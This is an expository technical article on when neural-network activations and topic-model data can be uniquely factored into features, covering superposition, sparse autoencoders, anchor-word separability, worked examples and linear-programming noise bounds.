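# Anchor-word separability and the recovery of feature dictionaries from neural activations under superposition

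## Splitting activations into features, and when the split is unique

Anchor-word separability is the assumption that every hidden factor behind a dataset has at least one observation that depends on that factor alone. The idea comes from the statistical study of text, where the factors are topics and the observation is a word that appears in only one topic. Researchers who interpret neural networks also look for hidden factors when they try to split a network's activations into meaningful parts, but many different sets of parts can account for the same activations.

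An activation vector is the list of d numbers that one layer of a network produces for one input. For Google's language model Gemma-2-9B, one of the models in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), d is 3,584. A feature is roughly a property of the input, such as "is in French". The usual hypothesis is that each feature has one fixed direction in the d-dimensional space, and that the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by a strength. As early evidence, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point to word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". Under this hypothesis, the features can be complicated functions of the input, but the vector must be a linear function of their strengths.

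The analyst observes only X, the d × N matrix whose columns are the activation vectors of N inputs. In matrix form, the hypothesis is X ≈ DZ. The dictionary D is a d × m matrix whose columns are the m feature directions. The code Z is an m × N matrix of non-negative feature strengths, with one column per input.

### The mixing ambiguity

This example has two dimensions, two features and three inputs. Feature A points along (1, 0) and feature B along (1, 1). The last column of the table uses an alternative dictionary, with directions (3, 1) and (3, 2).

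| Input | True strengths of A and B | Activation vector | Strengths in the rival dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | (2, 1) | 1/3 and 1/3 |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | (3, 1) | 1 and 0 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | (3, 2) | 0 and 1 |

Both dictionaries reproduce the activations exactly, and both use only non-negative strengths. The rival's directions are mixtures of the true ones (2A + B and A + 2B), and its code undoes the mixing. For any invertible m × m matrix M, the product (DM)(M⁻¹Z) equals DZ, so DM fits as well as D does. Requiring the code to be non-negative rules out many choices of M, but not the one in the table. Preferring sparse codes, meaning codes with many zeros, favors the wrong dictionary here, because the rival code has two zeros and the true code has none.

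A factorization is identifiable when the data, together with stated assumptions, rule out every M except the harmless ones. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, allow two harmless changes. Features can be reordered, because their order is arbitrary, and they can be rescaled, because doubling a direction and halving its strengths leaves the product unchanged. They also tie identifiability to the criterion that a method optimizes, so whether the same data determine the factors can depend on the criterion. Some ambiguities remain however much data is collected. If two features always occur together in a fixed proportion, the activations contain only their combined direction, and, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, no method that merely reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

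### Non-negative factorization and topic models

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) is the older version of this problem, in which both the dictionary and the code must be non-negative. Chemists used it in the 1990s to separate the spectra of mixed samples. It became famous in 1999, when Lee and Seung applied it to photographs of faces and recovered recognizable parts such as noses, ears and eyes. Fu and colleagues also find parts of faces when they apply NMF to 13,232 face images with 49 columns. They argue that this interpretability has a lot to do with uniqueness, because an arbitrary mixture of the true factors is hard to interpret. Neural network activations do not quite fit NMF, since feature directions can have negative entries. Fu and colleagues treat that case as a simple extension, to which many of the identifiability results carry over.

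Topic models apply the same factorization to text. They factor a words × documents table of word frequencies into a words × topics matrix and a topics × documents matrix. Each topic is a distribution over words. *Learning Topic Models* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2012) gives the example of a newspaper article that is one half politics, one third sports and one sixth entertainment. The singular value decomposition, the standard tool for factoring a matrix, recovers only the subspace spanned by the topics. It cannot identify the topics themselves, because any mixing matrix M leaves that subspace unchanged. Fu and colleagues give an example of mixing in practice, using two methods that each extract five topics from 1,683 news articles. One topic from latent Dirichlet allocation, a popular method with no known identifiability guarantee, contains "gm", "strike" and "flint" alongside "jonesboro", "school"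 and "shooting", combining a car workers' strike in Michigan with a school shooting in Arkansas. The other method, which is designed for identifiability, separates the two stories.

The ambiguity also has a geometric form. The convex hull of the activation vectors is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to one. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Its corners are the extreme points, and none of them is a weighted average of the other points. The cone is the set of all non-negative combinations of the vectors, which in two dimensions is a wedge that extends outward from the origin without end. Its edges are the extreme rays. In the example, the three activations form a triangle, so all three are extreme points of the hull, but only (3, 1) and (3, 2) lie on edges of the cone, while (2, 1) lies inside it.

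The hull is the natural choice for topic models because the topic shares in a document add up to one. Activation strengths need not add up to one, so the cone is usually used instead. If the strengths are non-negative, the cone of the dictionary must enclose the cone of the data, and in two dimensions any two rays that enclose the data can serve as the dictionary. In the example, the data have slopes from 1/3 to 2/3. The true directions have slopes 0 and 1, and the rival directions lie close to the edges of the data. Infinitely many other pairs also enclose the data, some between these two pairs and some wider than the true one.

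The coherence of a dictionary, μ, is the largest absolute cosine between two different directions. It is 0 when all directions are at right angles to each other and 1 when two of them lie on the same line, even if they point opposite ways. For A and B, which are 45° apart, μ is about 0.71.

### Superposition

A neuron here is a single coordinate of the activation vector, in a layer where the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things rather than to a single feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

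A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with d. Elhage and colleagues proposed that a network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions if it tolerates interference, meaning that a readout along one direction picks up a little of every other active feature that overlaps with it. When features are sparse (each one rarely active), interference is also rare, and a nonlinearity can filter out much of it. The group trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions. With dense features, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

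Their formal test for superposition is that WᵀW is not invertible. They write W for the matrix of feature directions, which is D in X ≈ DZ, so WᵀW contains the inner products between every pair of directions. It is not invertible exactly when the directions are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them, with weights not all zero, sums to zero. This always happens when m exceeds d, that is, when the dictionary is overcomplete.

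Directions can be non-orthogonal and still linearly independent. A and B have an inner product of 1, so they are not orthogonal, but they are independent and therefore pass the test for non-superposition. Anyone who knows them can recover the exact strengths behind any activation by inverting a matrix. Adding a third feature, C, along (0, 1) makes the directions dependent, since B = A + C. The activation (1, 1) could then come from B alone, or from A and C together. Even an analyst who knows the dictionary perfectly needs a further criterion to choose between them, such as a preference for the explanation with fewer active features.

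A dictionary can also be nearly orthogonal and heavily dependent at once. The 2026 work on Gemma-2-9B uses a dictionary of 131,072 features for those 3,584 dimensions, about 37 features per dimension. A classical result, the Welch bound, puts the coherence of any such dictionary at no less than √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))), which comes to about 0.016 here. So the geometry alone would permit every pair of directions to stand within a degree or so of a right angle. Yet the patterns of strengths that the dictionary sends to zero form a space of at least 127,488 dimensions, and adding any of them to a code leaves the activation unchanged. (Real dictionaries are unlikely to be so evenly spread. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, discuss evidence that related features cluster together.)

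Dependence can make feature strengths impossible to recover, as an example in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows. Three unit directions lie in a plane, 120° apart. If one feature is active with strength t, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the strengths exactly. If all three are active equally, the directions cancel, the activation is zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features. The example assumes the directions are known. Shi and colleagues treat finding them from activations as a separate and more demanding claim than reading values along known directions.

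Definitions of superposition vary. Prieto and colleagues require that features have non-zero inner products and that some decoder can recover them, so two non-orthogonal directions in a larger dictionary can count even if they are linearly independent. This definition suits the study of interference, but the older test is more useful for uniqueness because it identifies when a known dictionary stops determining the code.

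A polysemantic neuron also does not establish superposition in either sense. Shi and colleagues rotate two orthogonal features by 45°, so that each neuron responds to both, but the directions remain orthogonal and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

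Most NMF theory therefore does not cover network activations. Fu and colleagues assume that the factor matrices have full rank and that there are no more factors than dimensions, because most methods work under that condition. Topic models meet it. Arora and colleagues describe thousands or tens of thousands of words and typically 50 to 100 topics, so their dictionary has more rows than columns, the reverse of an overcomplete dictionary.

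### Sparse autoencoders

The main tool for estimating such a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to copy activation vectors through a wide hidden layer where only a few units may be active at once. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero to get the strengths. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a direction and adds up the results. Training reduces the squared error of the copy plus a penalty on the total strength. A popular variant, TopK, keeps only the k largest strengths. The decoder's columns serve as D and the hidden units' values as Z. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and analysed a dictionary of 4,096 features most closely.

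Researchers use these dictionaries to monitor what a network represents and to change its behaviour by turning a feature up or down. Both uses are safer if the dictionary's directions are the ones the network itself uses. A learned feature that mixes two of them, like the topic that merged a strike with a shooting, would fire on the wrong inputs, and editing it would change two things. Researchers disagree about whether a network has such a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues are agnostic. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, regard the result as a useful decomposition rather than a list of what the model actually uses, because SAEs that differ only in their random starting point learn many different features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, take the opposite view and prove that if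 an exact sparse dictionary exists and its features combine richly enough, no equally economical dictionary can replace it.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines an SAE as identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. This definition can be tested even though nobody can inspect the true dictionary of a trained language model. Identifiability in this sense is necessary for recovering the true dictionary, as the paper says, but it is not sufficient. In the three-input example above, a method that looks for the sparsest exact fit with two directions and non-negative strengths will return (3, 1) and (3, 2) on every run, and neither is a true feature.

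## What the anchor assumption says and why it gives uniqueness

Topic models avoid the mixing ambiguity by making an extra assumption about words. Here X is the table of word frequencies, the dictionary D holds the probability of each word within each topic, and the code Z holds the share of each topic in each document. Words correspond to neurons, and documents to inputs. An anchor word has exactly one non-zero entry in its row of D, so only one topic produces it. D is separable if every topic has at least one anchor word. If the anchor words were known, moving one per topic to the top of the vocabulary would give D a diagonal block Λ, with one positive entry per topic, above a block Γ of arbitrary non-negative numbers for all the other words.

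Arora and colleagues, who brought the assumption to topic models in 2012, give "soccer" as a possible anchor for sports. If "soccer" occurs in a document, sports is part of that document's mixture of topics. The word does not have to occur in every article about sports, and a typical document may well contain no anchor words at all. Arora and colleagues call D p-separable if every topic has an anchor word whose probability within that topic is at least p.

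Because words far outnumber topics, the assumption constrains only a small fraction of the rows of D. Earlier methods that provably found the topics assumed a single topic per document, which constrains every column of Z. Anchors are more plausible in some texts than in others. Tran, Liu and Donnat (*Sparse topic modeling via spectral decomposition and thresholding*, 2023) expect them in a collection of research papers, which has many specialized words, but doubt that a collection of high school English essays would have them.

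### Images made of parts

The assumption originated in work on images. In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003), Donoho and Stodden asked when the method that Lee and Seung had applied to faces finds the right parts. They began with a case where it cannot. If every pixel in every image is brighter than some fixed positive amount, the edges of the cone enclosing the data can be tilted while the cone still contains the data, so many different sets of non-negative parts fit equally well. A unique decomposition therefore requires some zeros in the data.

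Donoho and Stodden then described a family of images that has enough of them. Each image is a sum of parts, and each part can take several positions. Every part in every position has a pixel that lights up for it alone, which is the anchor assumption with pixels in place of words. The dataset also contains every combination of positions. They proved that, under these rules, only one non-negative factorization with the right number of parts exists, up to order and scale. Their test set, Swimmer, shows a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions, which makes 4⁴ = 256 images. Lee and Seung's code recovered all 16 limb positions, but several of them also contained "ghosts" of the figure's torso, which is the same in every image.

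### The proof

*Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2011) showed that anchors also make the factors easy to find, and the same argument proves that the factors are unique. A topic's hidden row is its row in Z, which lists the topic's share of each document.

A word's row in X is a sum over topics of the word's probability in each topic times that topic's hidden row in Z. If anchors are exact, as assumed here, all but one of these terms are zero for an anchor word, so its row in X is a scaled copy of a row of Z. Z is therefore "hiding in plain sight" in the data, as Arora and colleagues put it, and the analyst's only problem is to find which rows of X belong to anchor words.

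Because D is non-negative, each remaining word's row in X is a non-negative combination of hidden rows, and therefore of anchor rows. Every row of X thus lies in the cone of the anchor rows.

Next, we divide each row of X by its total. This needs Z to be non-negative too, since otherwise a total could be zero or negative. The normalized row shows how a word's occurrences are spread over the documents, regardless of whether the word is common or rare. If s_k is the total of topic k's hidden row, the normalized row of word i is a weighted average of the normalized hidden rows, with weight D_ik s_k / Σ_l D_il s_l on topic k. These weights are non-negative and add up to one, so every word's normalized row lies in the convex hull of the normalized hidden rows, and each anchor word's row equals the normalized hidden row of its topic.

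The last premise is that the normalized hidden rows are simplicial, meaning that none of them lies in the convex hull of the others. Each is then a corner of the data. A word that several topics share cannot land on a corner, because its normalized row is a weighted average of several hidden rows. If that average equaled one of the hidden rows, solving for that row would express it as an average of the others, contradicting the premise. So the words at the corners are exactly the anchor words.

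A set of points has only one set of corners, so any two factorizations that satisfy these premises have the same hidden rows, up to order and scale.

With Z determined, the analyst finds D by writing each remaining word as a weighted average of the corners. The simplicial premise is slightly too weak to make these weights unique. For example, the four corners of a square are simplicial, but its center lies halfway between either pair of opposite corners. Linearly independent hidden rows make the weights unique, so *Nonnegative matrix factorizations and related compositional models* (2025) states the uniqueness theorem with the condition that X, D and Z all have the same rank. The scale of each topic remains free until the analyst requires the columns of D to sum to one. *Testing Hypotheses of Covariate Effects on Topics of Discourse* (Phelan and Campbell, 2025) shows that this requirement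 determines every entry of Λ.

Swimmer's torso shows what goes wrong without the last premise. The torso has pixels of its own, so it has an anchor. But it appears in all 256 images, and each image shows the left arm in exactly one of its four positions, so the torso's normalized hidden row is the average of the rows for those four positions. The same holds for each of the other limbs. The torso's row is therefore not a corner, and a factorization can distribute the torso's pixels over the limbs in many ways without error, which fits the ghosts that Donoho and Stodden saw.

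Arora and colleagues observe that one can assume without loss of generality that the hidden rows are simplicial, meaning that no row is a weighted average of the others. If one topic's row is such an average, deleting that topic and redistributing its words among the remaining topics leaves an exact factorization that is still separable. This is harmless if the goal is to find any small factorization of the data, but it removes a true part if the goal is to recover all of them.

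### Three topics and six words

In this example, an analyst sees the frequencies of six words in three documents and knows that there are three topics.

| Word | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Total | Normalized row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| soccer | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.60 | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) |
| senator | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 | (0.20, 0.50, 0.30) |
| dividend | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.10 | (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) |
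| win | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.80 | (0.425, 0.35, 0.225) |
| budget | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.40 | (0.15, 0.30, 0.55) |
| year | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 1.00 | (0.27, 0.36, 0.37) |

The corners are easy to spot here. "Soccer" has the largest first coordinate, 0.50, and an average can never exceed its largest member, so no average of the other five words can reproduce it. "Senator" has the largest second coordinate and "dividend" the largest third. (In larger problems corners do not always stand out along a single coordinate, and a linear program does the checking.)

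To place "win", the analyst looks for three weights that add up to one and combine the corner rows into (0.425, 0.35, 0.225). The only solution is 3/4 on "soccer", 1/4 on "senator" and 0 on "dividend". "Budget" is half "senator" and half "dividend", and "year" is 0.3 "soccer", 0.5 "senator" and 0.2 "dividend". All these weights are non-negative, which confirms that "win", "budget" and "year" are not corners.

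The weights describe where a word's occurrences come from, and D should contain the probability of the word within a topic. Multiplying each word's weights by its total gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 for "soccer", "win" and "year" in the first column, which add up to 1.5. The other two columns add up to 1.0 and 0.5. Dividing each column by its sum gives D:

| Word | Sports | Politics | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
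| soccer | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| senator | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| dividend | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| win | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| budget | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| year | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Multiplying the corner rows by the same column sums gives Z. Sports makes up 0.75, 0.45 and 0.30 of the three documents, politics 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, and the economy 0.05, 0.05 and 0.40. The method recovers the topics even though every document mixes all three.

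The argument does not require orthogonal topics, and these are far from orthogonal. The columns for politics and the economy have a cosine of 0.80, an angle of about 37°. The topics may also be correlated across documents. *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling* (Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos, 2016) contrasts this with methods that drop the anchor words and use the joint frequencies of three words at a time. Those methods need uncorrelated topics, but politics and the economy are clearly correlated.

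Separability forces the columns of D to be linearly independent. Suppose some combination of columns sums to zero. In the row for "soccer", only the sports column has a non-zero entry, so no other column can cancel it and its weight in the combination must be zero. The same argument applies to every other topic, because each has an anchor word. A separable D therefore cannot have more topics than words.

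### Unique among separable factorizations

Non-negativity alone would not make the factorization in the example unique. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) gives a method for constructing rivals. It adds half of the sports column to the politics column and compensates by subtracting half of the politics shares from the sports shares. After rescaling, the rival "politics" topic gives "soccer" a probability of 0.13, "senator" 0.07, "win" 0.27, "budget" 0.13 and "year" 0.40. Its shares in the three documents are 0.30, 0.75 and 0.45, while those of sports fall to 0.65, 0.20 and 0.15. The rival is a valid topic model, with non-negative entries and columns that sum to one, and it reproduces the frequencies exactly. It violates only the anchor assumption, because "soccer" now belongs to two topics and sports has no anchor left.

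A separable D therefore makes the factorization unique only among separable factorizations, not among all non-negative ones. The subtraction worked because every document that contains politics also contains sports. Gillis and Rajkó prove that uniqueness among all non-negative factorizations requires that, for every pair of topics, each topic is absent from some document that contains the other, and the same for words within topics. They also show that uniqueness is guaranteed if both D and Z are separable. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) notes that the early uniqueness theorems also needed a pattern of zeros in the second factor. In Donoho and Stodden's theorem, those zeros come from the rule that all combinations of positions occur. Arora and colleagues could drop that rule because their algorithm considers only separable factorizations.

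This makes the result only as good as the assumption, and the data may not reveal a false one.

### When a topic has no clean anchor

Suppose that "soccer" disappears from the vocabulary, so that sports has only shared words. "Win" then becomes a corner, and the remaining words still fit exactly, with "year" now at 0.4 "win", 0.4 "senator" and 0.2 "dividend". The analyst gets a separable factorization with three topics and zero error, but the topic anchored by "win" is really three quarters sports and one quarter politics. Checking the fit cannot reveal this mistake, though a richer vocabulary sometimes can. If the documents also contain "bonus", which only sports and the economy share, then "win" and "bonus" are both corners, and the analyst can tell that something is wrong because there are four corners for three topics.

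Two topics cannot share an anchor, because a word with two non-zero entries in its row is by definition an anchor for neither. If men's and women's soccer are separate topics and "goalkeeper" is the most distinctive word of both, its normalized row lies on the line between their hidden rows. If every word in the two topics divides between them in the same proportion, the analyst finds a single corner and a merged topic. Anchors also cannot separate two topics that always occur in a fixed ratio, because even perfect anchors for each would have the same normalized row. Having several anchors for one topic is harmless, because Arora and colleagues ignore exact copies when they test whether a word is a corner.

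Real anchors are rarely perfect. If "soccer" has a probability of 0.02 in politics and 0.4 in sports, then with the totals in the example, about 97% of its occurrences still come from sports, and the corner moves about 3% of the way toward politics. The recovered topic is slightly contaminated. Arora and colleagues treat this deviation as noise, which a version of their algorithm tolerates up to a limit. The deviation also depends on how common the topics are, because the weights in the proof multiply each probability by the topic's total. If politics were twenty times as common in the collection as sports, half of all occurrences of "soccer" would come from politics. The word would then be useless as an anchor, even though it is twenty times as probable in a sports text as in a politics text.

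### Short documents

The example used exact frequencies. A real document of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 leaves at least 99% of its column in X at zero, whatever the true probabilities are. Arora and colleagues, in the 2012 paper, therefore replace the word-document table with a table of word pairs. They split each document's words into two halves, count how often word i in one half accompanies word j in the other, and average over all documents. Given the document's mixture of topics, the two halves are independent samples, so the sampling noise averages out as documents accumulate. The table approaches

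Q = D R Dᵀ,

where R is a topics × topics matrix that holds the average product of the shares of each pair of topics.

The earlier argument also applies to Q if we treat it as the product of D and RDᵀ, with the rows of RDᵀ as the hidden rows. D is still separable, so the anchor words are again the corners. The normalized row for "soccer" now describes how probable each other word is in the same document. Huang and colleagues point out another practical advantage, that Q does not grow with the number of documents.

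Once the anchors are known, D and R can be computed from Q. The block of Q whose rows and columns are both anchors equals ΛRΛ, and the full anchor rows equal ΛRDᵀ. Because the columns of D sum to one, each row of ΛRDᵀ has the same sum as the corresponding row of ΛR. Let t be the vector of these sums. Solving ΛRΛv = t gives a vector v whose entries are the reciprocals of the diagonal entries of Λ. With Λ known, the anchor block gives R, and multiplying the anchor rows on the left by (ΛR)⁻¹ gives Dᵀ. These steps require R to be invertible, which is another form of the linear independence requirement.

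With enough documents, the estimate of D can get as close to the truth as desired, even if each document is short. The number of documents the theorem requires can grow as 1/p⁶, where p is the probability of the rarest anchor, so halving p can multiply that number by 64.

The topic mixture of an individual document has to be estimated from that document's own words. If a document is half sports and half politics, the estimated share of sports from 100 words has a standard error of five percentage points, even if every word reveals its topic. Adding other documents does not reduce this error. Arora and colleagues note that Z cannot be recovered to arbitrary accuracy even when D and the distribution of the mixtures are known. We can learn only R, the average tendency of topics to appear together. For short documents, the guarantee therefore covers the dictionary but not the code.

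### The general problem is hard

Without anchors, no known efficient method solves every case of non-negative factorization, even when the data are exact. Vavasis (2007), in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization*, proved that exact non-negative factorization is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for every case would also yield one for each of a huge class of problems widely believed to have none. The proof first turns factorization into the geometric problem of finding a simplex (a triangle, in two dimensions) that contains a given cloud of points and stays inside a given polyhedron.

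The difficulty appears in a small case where the polyhedron is the unit square and the points are (0, ½), (1, ½), (½, ¼) and (½, ¾). Exactly two triangles lie inside the square and contain all four points. One has the left side of the square as an edge and the midpoint of the right side as its third corner, and the other is its mirror image. Vavasis uses the choice between them to represent a true-or-false variable, and combines many such choices so that finding a simplex amounts to solving a logical puzzle. The anchor assumption would remove the choice by requiring the triangle's corners to be among the points. This case is not separable, because all four points are corners of their hull, so no triangle with three of them as corners contains the fourth.

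Later authors often described the result as NP-completeness, which would imply that a proposed answer always has a short certificate. *A universality theorem for nonnegative matrix factorizations* (2016) corrects this and shows that the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

In principle, the problem is easier when the number of topics, r, is small. In 2011, Arora and colleagues gave an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for any fixed r. A later improvement reduced the exponent to the order of r², which is still in the thousands for 50 topics. Arora and colleagues also showed that an exponent growing more slowly than r would give an unexpectedly fast algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. With separability, the running time is polynomial in the numbers of words, documents and topics together.

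Arora and colleagues proved in 2012 that finding the topic matrix under which a given set of documents is most probable is NP-hard, even if the matrix must be separable. Their algorithm instead recovers the topics when the documents come from a separable model, with no guarantee of finding the best fit for documents that do not.

Noise makes factorization harder, even with two factors. Exact factorization is easy in that case because the enclosing simplex is a line segment. But *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Vandaele, 2026) proves that finding the best approximate factorization with two factors is NP-hard, even when all the entries are integers of moderate size. Colbrook had posted an AI-generated proof of NP-hardness for the same problem in September 2026.

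## Finding anchors by convex optimization, and how much noise the guarantee tolerates

With anchors, factoring the data reduces to finding the corners of a cloud of points. The obvious way is to test whether each point is a weighted average of the others. Arora and colleagues did this in 2011, using a linear program for each test. A linear program has a linear objective and linear constraints, and standard software can solve it to the true optimum. *Factoring nonnegative matrices with linear programs* (Bittorf, Recht and colleagues, 2012) replaced the separate tests with a single linear program that finds all the anchors together.

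### What is convex

A set of solutions is convex if the average of any two solutions is also a solution. In an optimization problem with a convex set of solutions and a convex objective, every local optimum is also a global one, so an algorithm that keeps improving cannot get stuck at a worse solution. Factoring X into DZ is not convex, because both factors are unknown and are multiplied together. For example, two triangles solve Vavasis's unit square problem, but averaging their corners gives three points on a vertical line, which are not a solution.

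Bittorf and colleagues removed one of the unknowns by using X as its own dictionary. This works if the data are separable, because every hidden row then appears in X, up to scale. For N data points, the program solves for an N × N matrix C with CX = X, an equation that is linear in C because X is known. Row i of C contains the weights that express data point i as a combination of all the data points.

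The equation alone says nothing about anchors, since the identity matrix satisfies it by building every point from itself. The analyst wants recipes that draw on as few points as possible, so that most columns of C are zero. Counting non-zero columns is not convex, and the program uses a convex substitute. For rows of X that sum to one, it is:

minimize Σ_j p_j C_jj, subject to

1. CX = X
2. C_ij ≥ 0 for all i and j
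3. Σ_j C_jj = r
4. C_jj ≤ 1 for all j
5. C_ij ≤ C_jj for all i and j

The diagonal entry C_jj is the weight of point j as a candidate anchor. Constraint 3 makes these weights sum to r, the number of hidden factors, which excludes the identity matrix whenever there are more points than factors. Constraint 4 caps each weight at one. It is redundant with exact data, because the rows of X sum to one and so the rows of C must too, but it matters once there is noise. Constraint 5 prevents any recipe from using more of point j than its weight as an anchor, so a point with weight zero drops out of every recipe. The objective coefficients p_j can be any distinct numbers and only break ties.

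Pan, Leplat and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Provably-Correct and Robust Convex Model for Smooth Separable NMF* why the sum of the diagonal can replace a count of the non-zero columns. Constraint 5 makes each diagonal entry the largest in its column, so the sum of the diagonal equals the sum of the column maxima, which is a standard convex substitute for that count.

### The program on six words

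For the six words in the earlier example, with their normalized rows as X and r = 3, only one matrix satisfies all the constraints:

| Recipe for | soccer | senator | dividend | win | budget | year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| soccer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| senator | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dividend | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| win | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| budget | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
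| year | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Soccer" is a corner, so no mixture that includes other words can reproduce it, and its diagonal entry must be 1. The same goes for "senator" and "dividend". These three entries use up the total weight, so the other diagonal entries are zero, and constraint 5 then makes every entry in their columns zero. The remaining entries are the weights that the earlier section found by hand.

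The costs matter when an anchor has a copy. Suppose "goal" has the same normalized row as "soccer". Each can replace the other, so the program can divide one unit of weight between them in any proportion. If "goal" has the lower cost, the optimum puts the whole unit on "goal". Without constraint 5, the program could build "soccer" entirely from "goal" and "goal" entirely from "soccer", give both a diagonal entry of zero, and put the spare unit on a word that is not an anchor.

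Without "soccer", the program returns "win" as an anchor, as inspecting the corners did. If we then add "bonus", the program has no solution, because each of the four corners must have a weight of one and the total weight is three.

### The noise theorem

With noise, the analyst sees X = Y + Δ, where Y is exactly separable and Δ is the error. The program then replaces CX = X with the weaker demand that each row of CX lie within 2ε of the corresponding row of X. The factor of two arises because a recipe that is right for Y inherits an error of up to ε from the point it builds and another ε from the anchors it uses. The theorem of Bittorf and colleagues guarantees that the program identifies the anchors correctly if

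ε < min{αd₀, α²} / (9(r + 1)).

All distances here are ℓ₁ distances, which add up the absolute differences between two rows, entry by entry. The symbols mean the following:

- ε is an upper bound on the error in any single row, so every row of Δ has absolute values that add up to at most ε.
- α measures how sharply the corners stick out. Each normalized hidden row lies at least α from the convex hull of the others, which makes the rows α-robustly simplicial.
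- d₀ is a margin around the anchors. Every data point that is not an anchor lies at least d₀ from every anchor.
- r is the number of hidden factors.

The theorem also promises non-negative factors whose product differs from X by at most 2ε in any row.

In the six-word example, the least prominent corner is "senator", which lies about 0.47 from the line between "soccer" and "dividend", so α ≈ 0.47. The non-anchor closest to an anchor is "win", which is 0.15 from "soccer", so d₀ = 0.15. The bound is then 0.07/36, or about 0.0019. Rounding the row for "win" to (0.43, 0.35, 0.22) changes it by 0.01, about five times the bound, yet the three corners are still easy to identify. Estimating the row for "soccer" by counting would require roughly 300,000 occurrences of the word to reduce the typical error to 0.0019.

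The guarantee tolerates less noise as the number of factors r grows. For r = 100 with α = d₀ = 0.5, the bound is 0.25/909, or about 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. For r = 4,096, the size of the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, it is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ even with α and d₀ near 1. These are worst-case bounds for non-negative rows that sum to one. Activations have negative entries and their feature strengths have no fixed total, so the second figure only illustrates the scale.

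### Where the number of factors comes from

*Robustness Analysis of Hottopixx, a Linear Programming Model for Factoring Nonnegative Matrices* (Gillis, 2012) gives a sharper analysis of the same program and shows why r appears in the bound. Gillis measures the corners by κ, the smallest distance from a normalized hidden row to the cone of the others rather than to their hull. For non-negative rows that sum to one, the two measures are nearly interchangeable, since κ ≤ α ≤ 2κ. He replaces d₀ with β, the largest weight of any single factor in a non-anchor point. In the six-word example, β is 0.75, the share of "soccer" in "win".

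If an anchor's own weight in its recipe is less than one, other points must supply the rest. Those points contain at most a share β of the anchor's factor, so at least 1 − β of what they supply comes from other factors, and each unit of that produces an error of at least κ. The program allows only a small error, so the anchor's own weight must be at least 1 − 9ε/(κ(1 − β)).

The anchors must also outrank every other point. If each of the r anchors has a weight above r/(r + 1), the weight left over for all the other points together is below r/(r + 1), so none of them can overtake an anchor. With 100 factors, each anchor has to keep more than 100/101 of its unit. Combining the two conditions gives Gillis's bound,

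ε ≤ κ(1 − β) / (9(r + 1)).

This removes the α² from the original theorem, which helps when the corners are shallow, but r stays in the denominator. A better proof could not remove it, because Gillis constructed data, for any r ≥ 3, on which the program fails at a noise level below κ/(r − 1).

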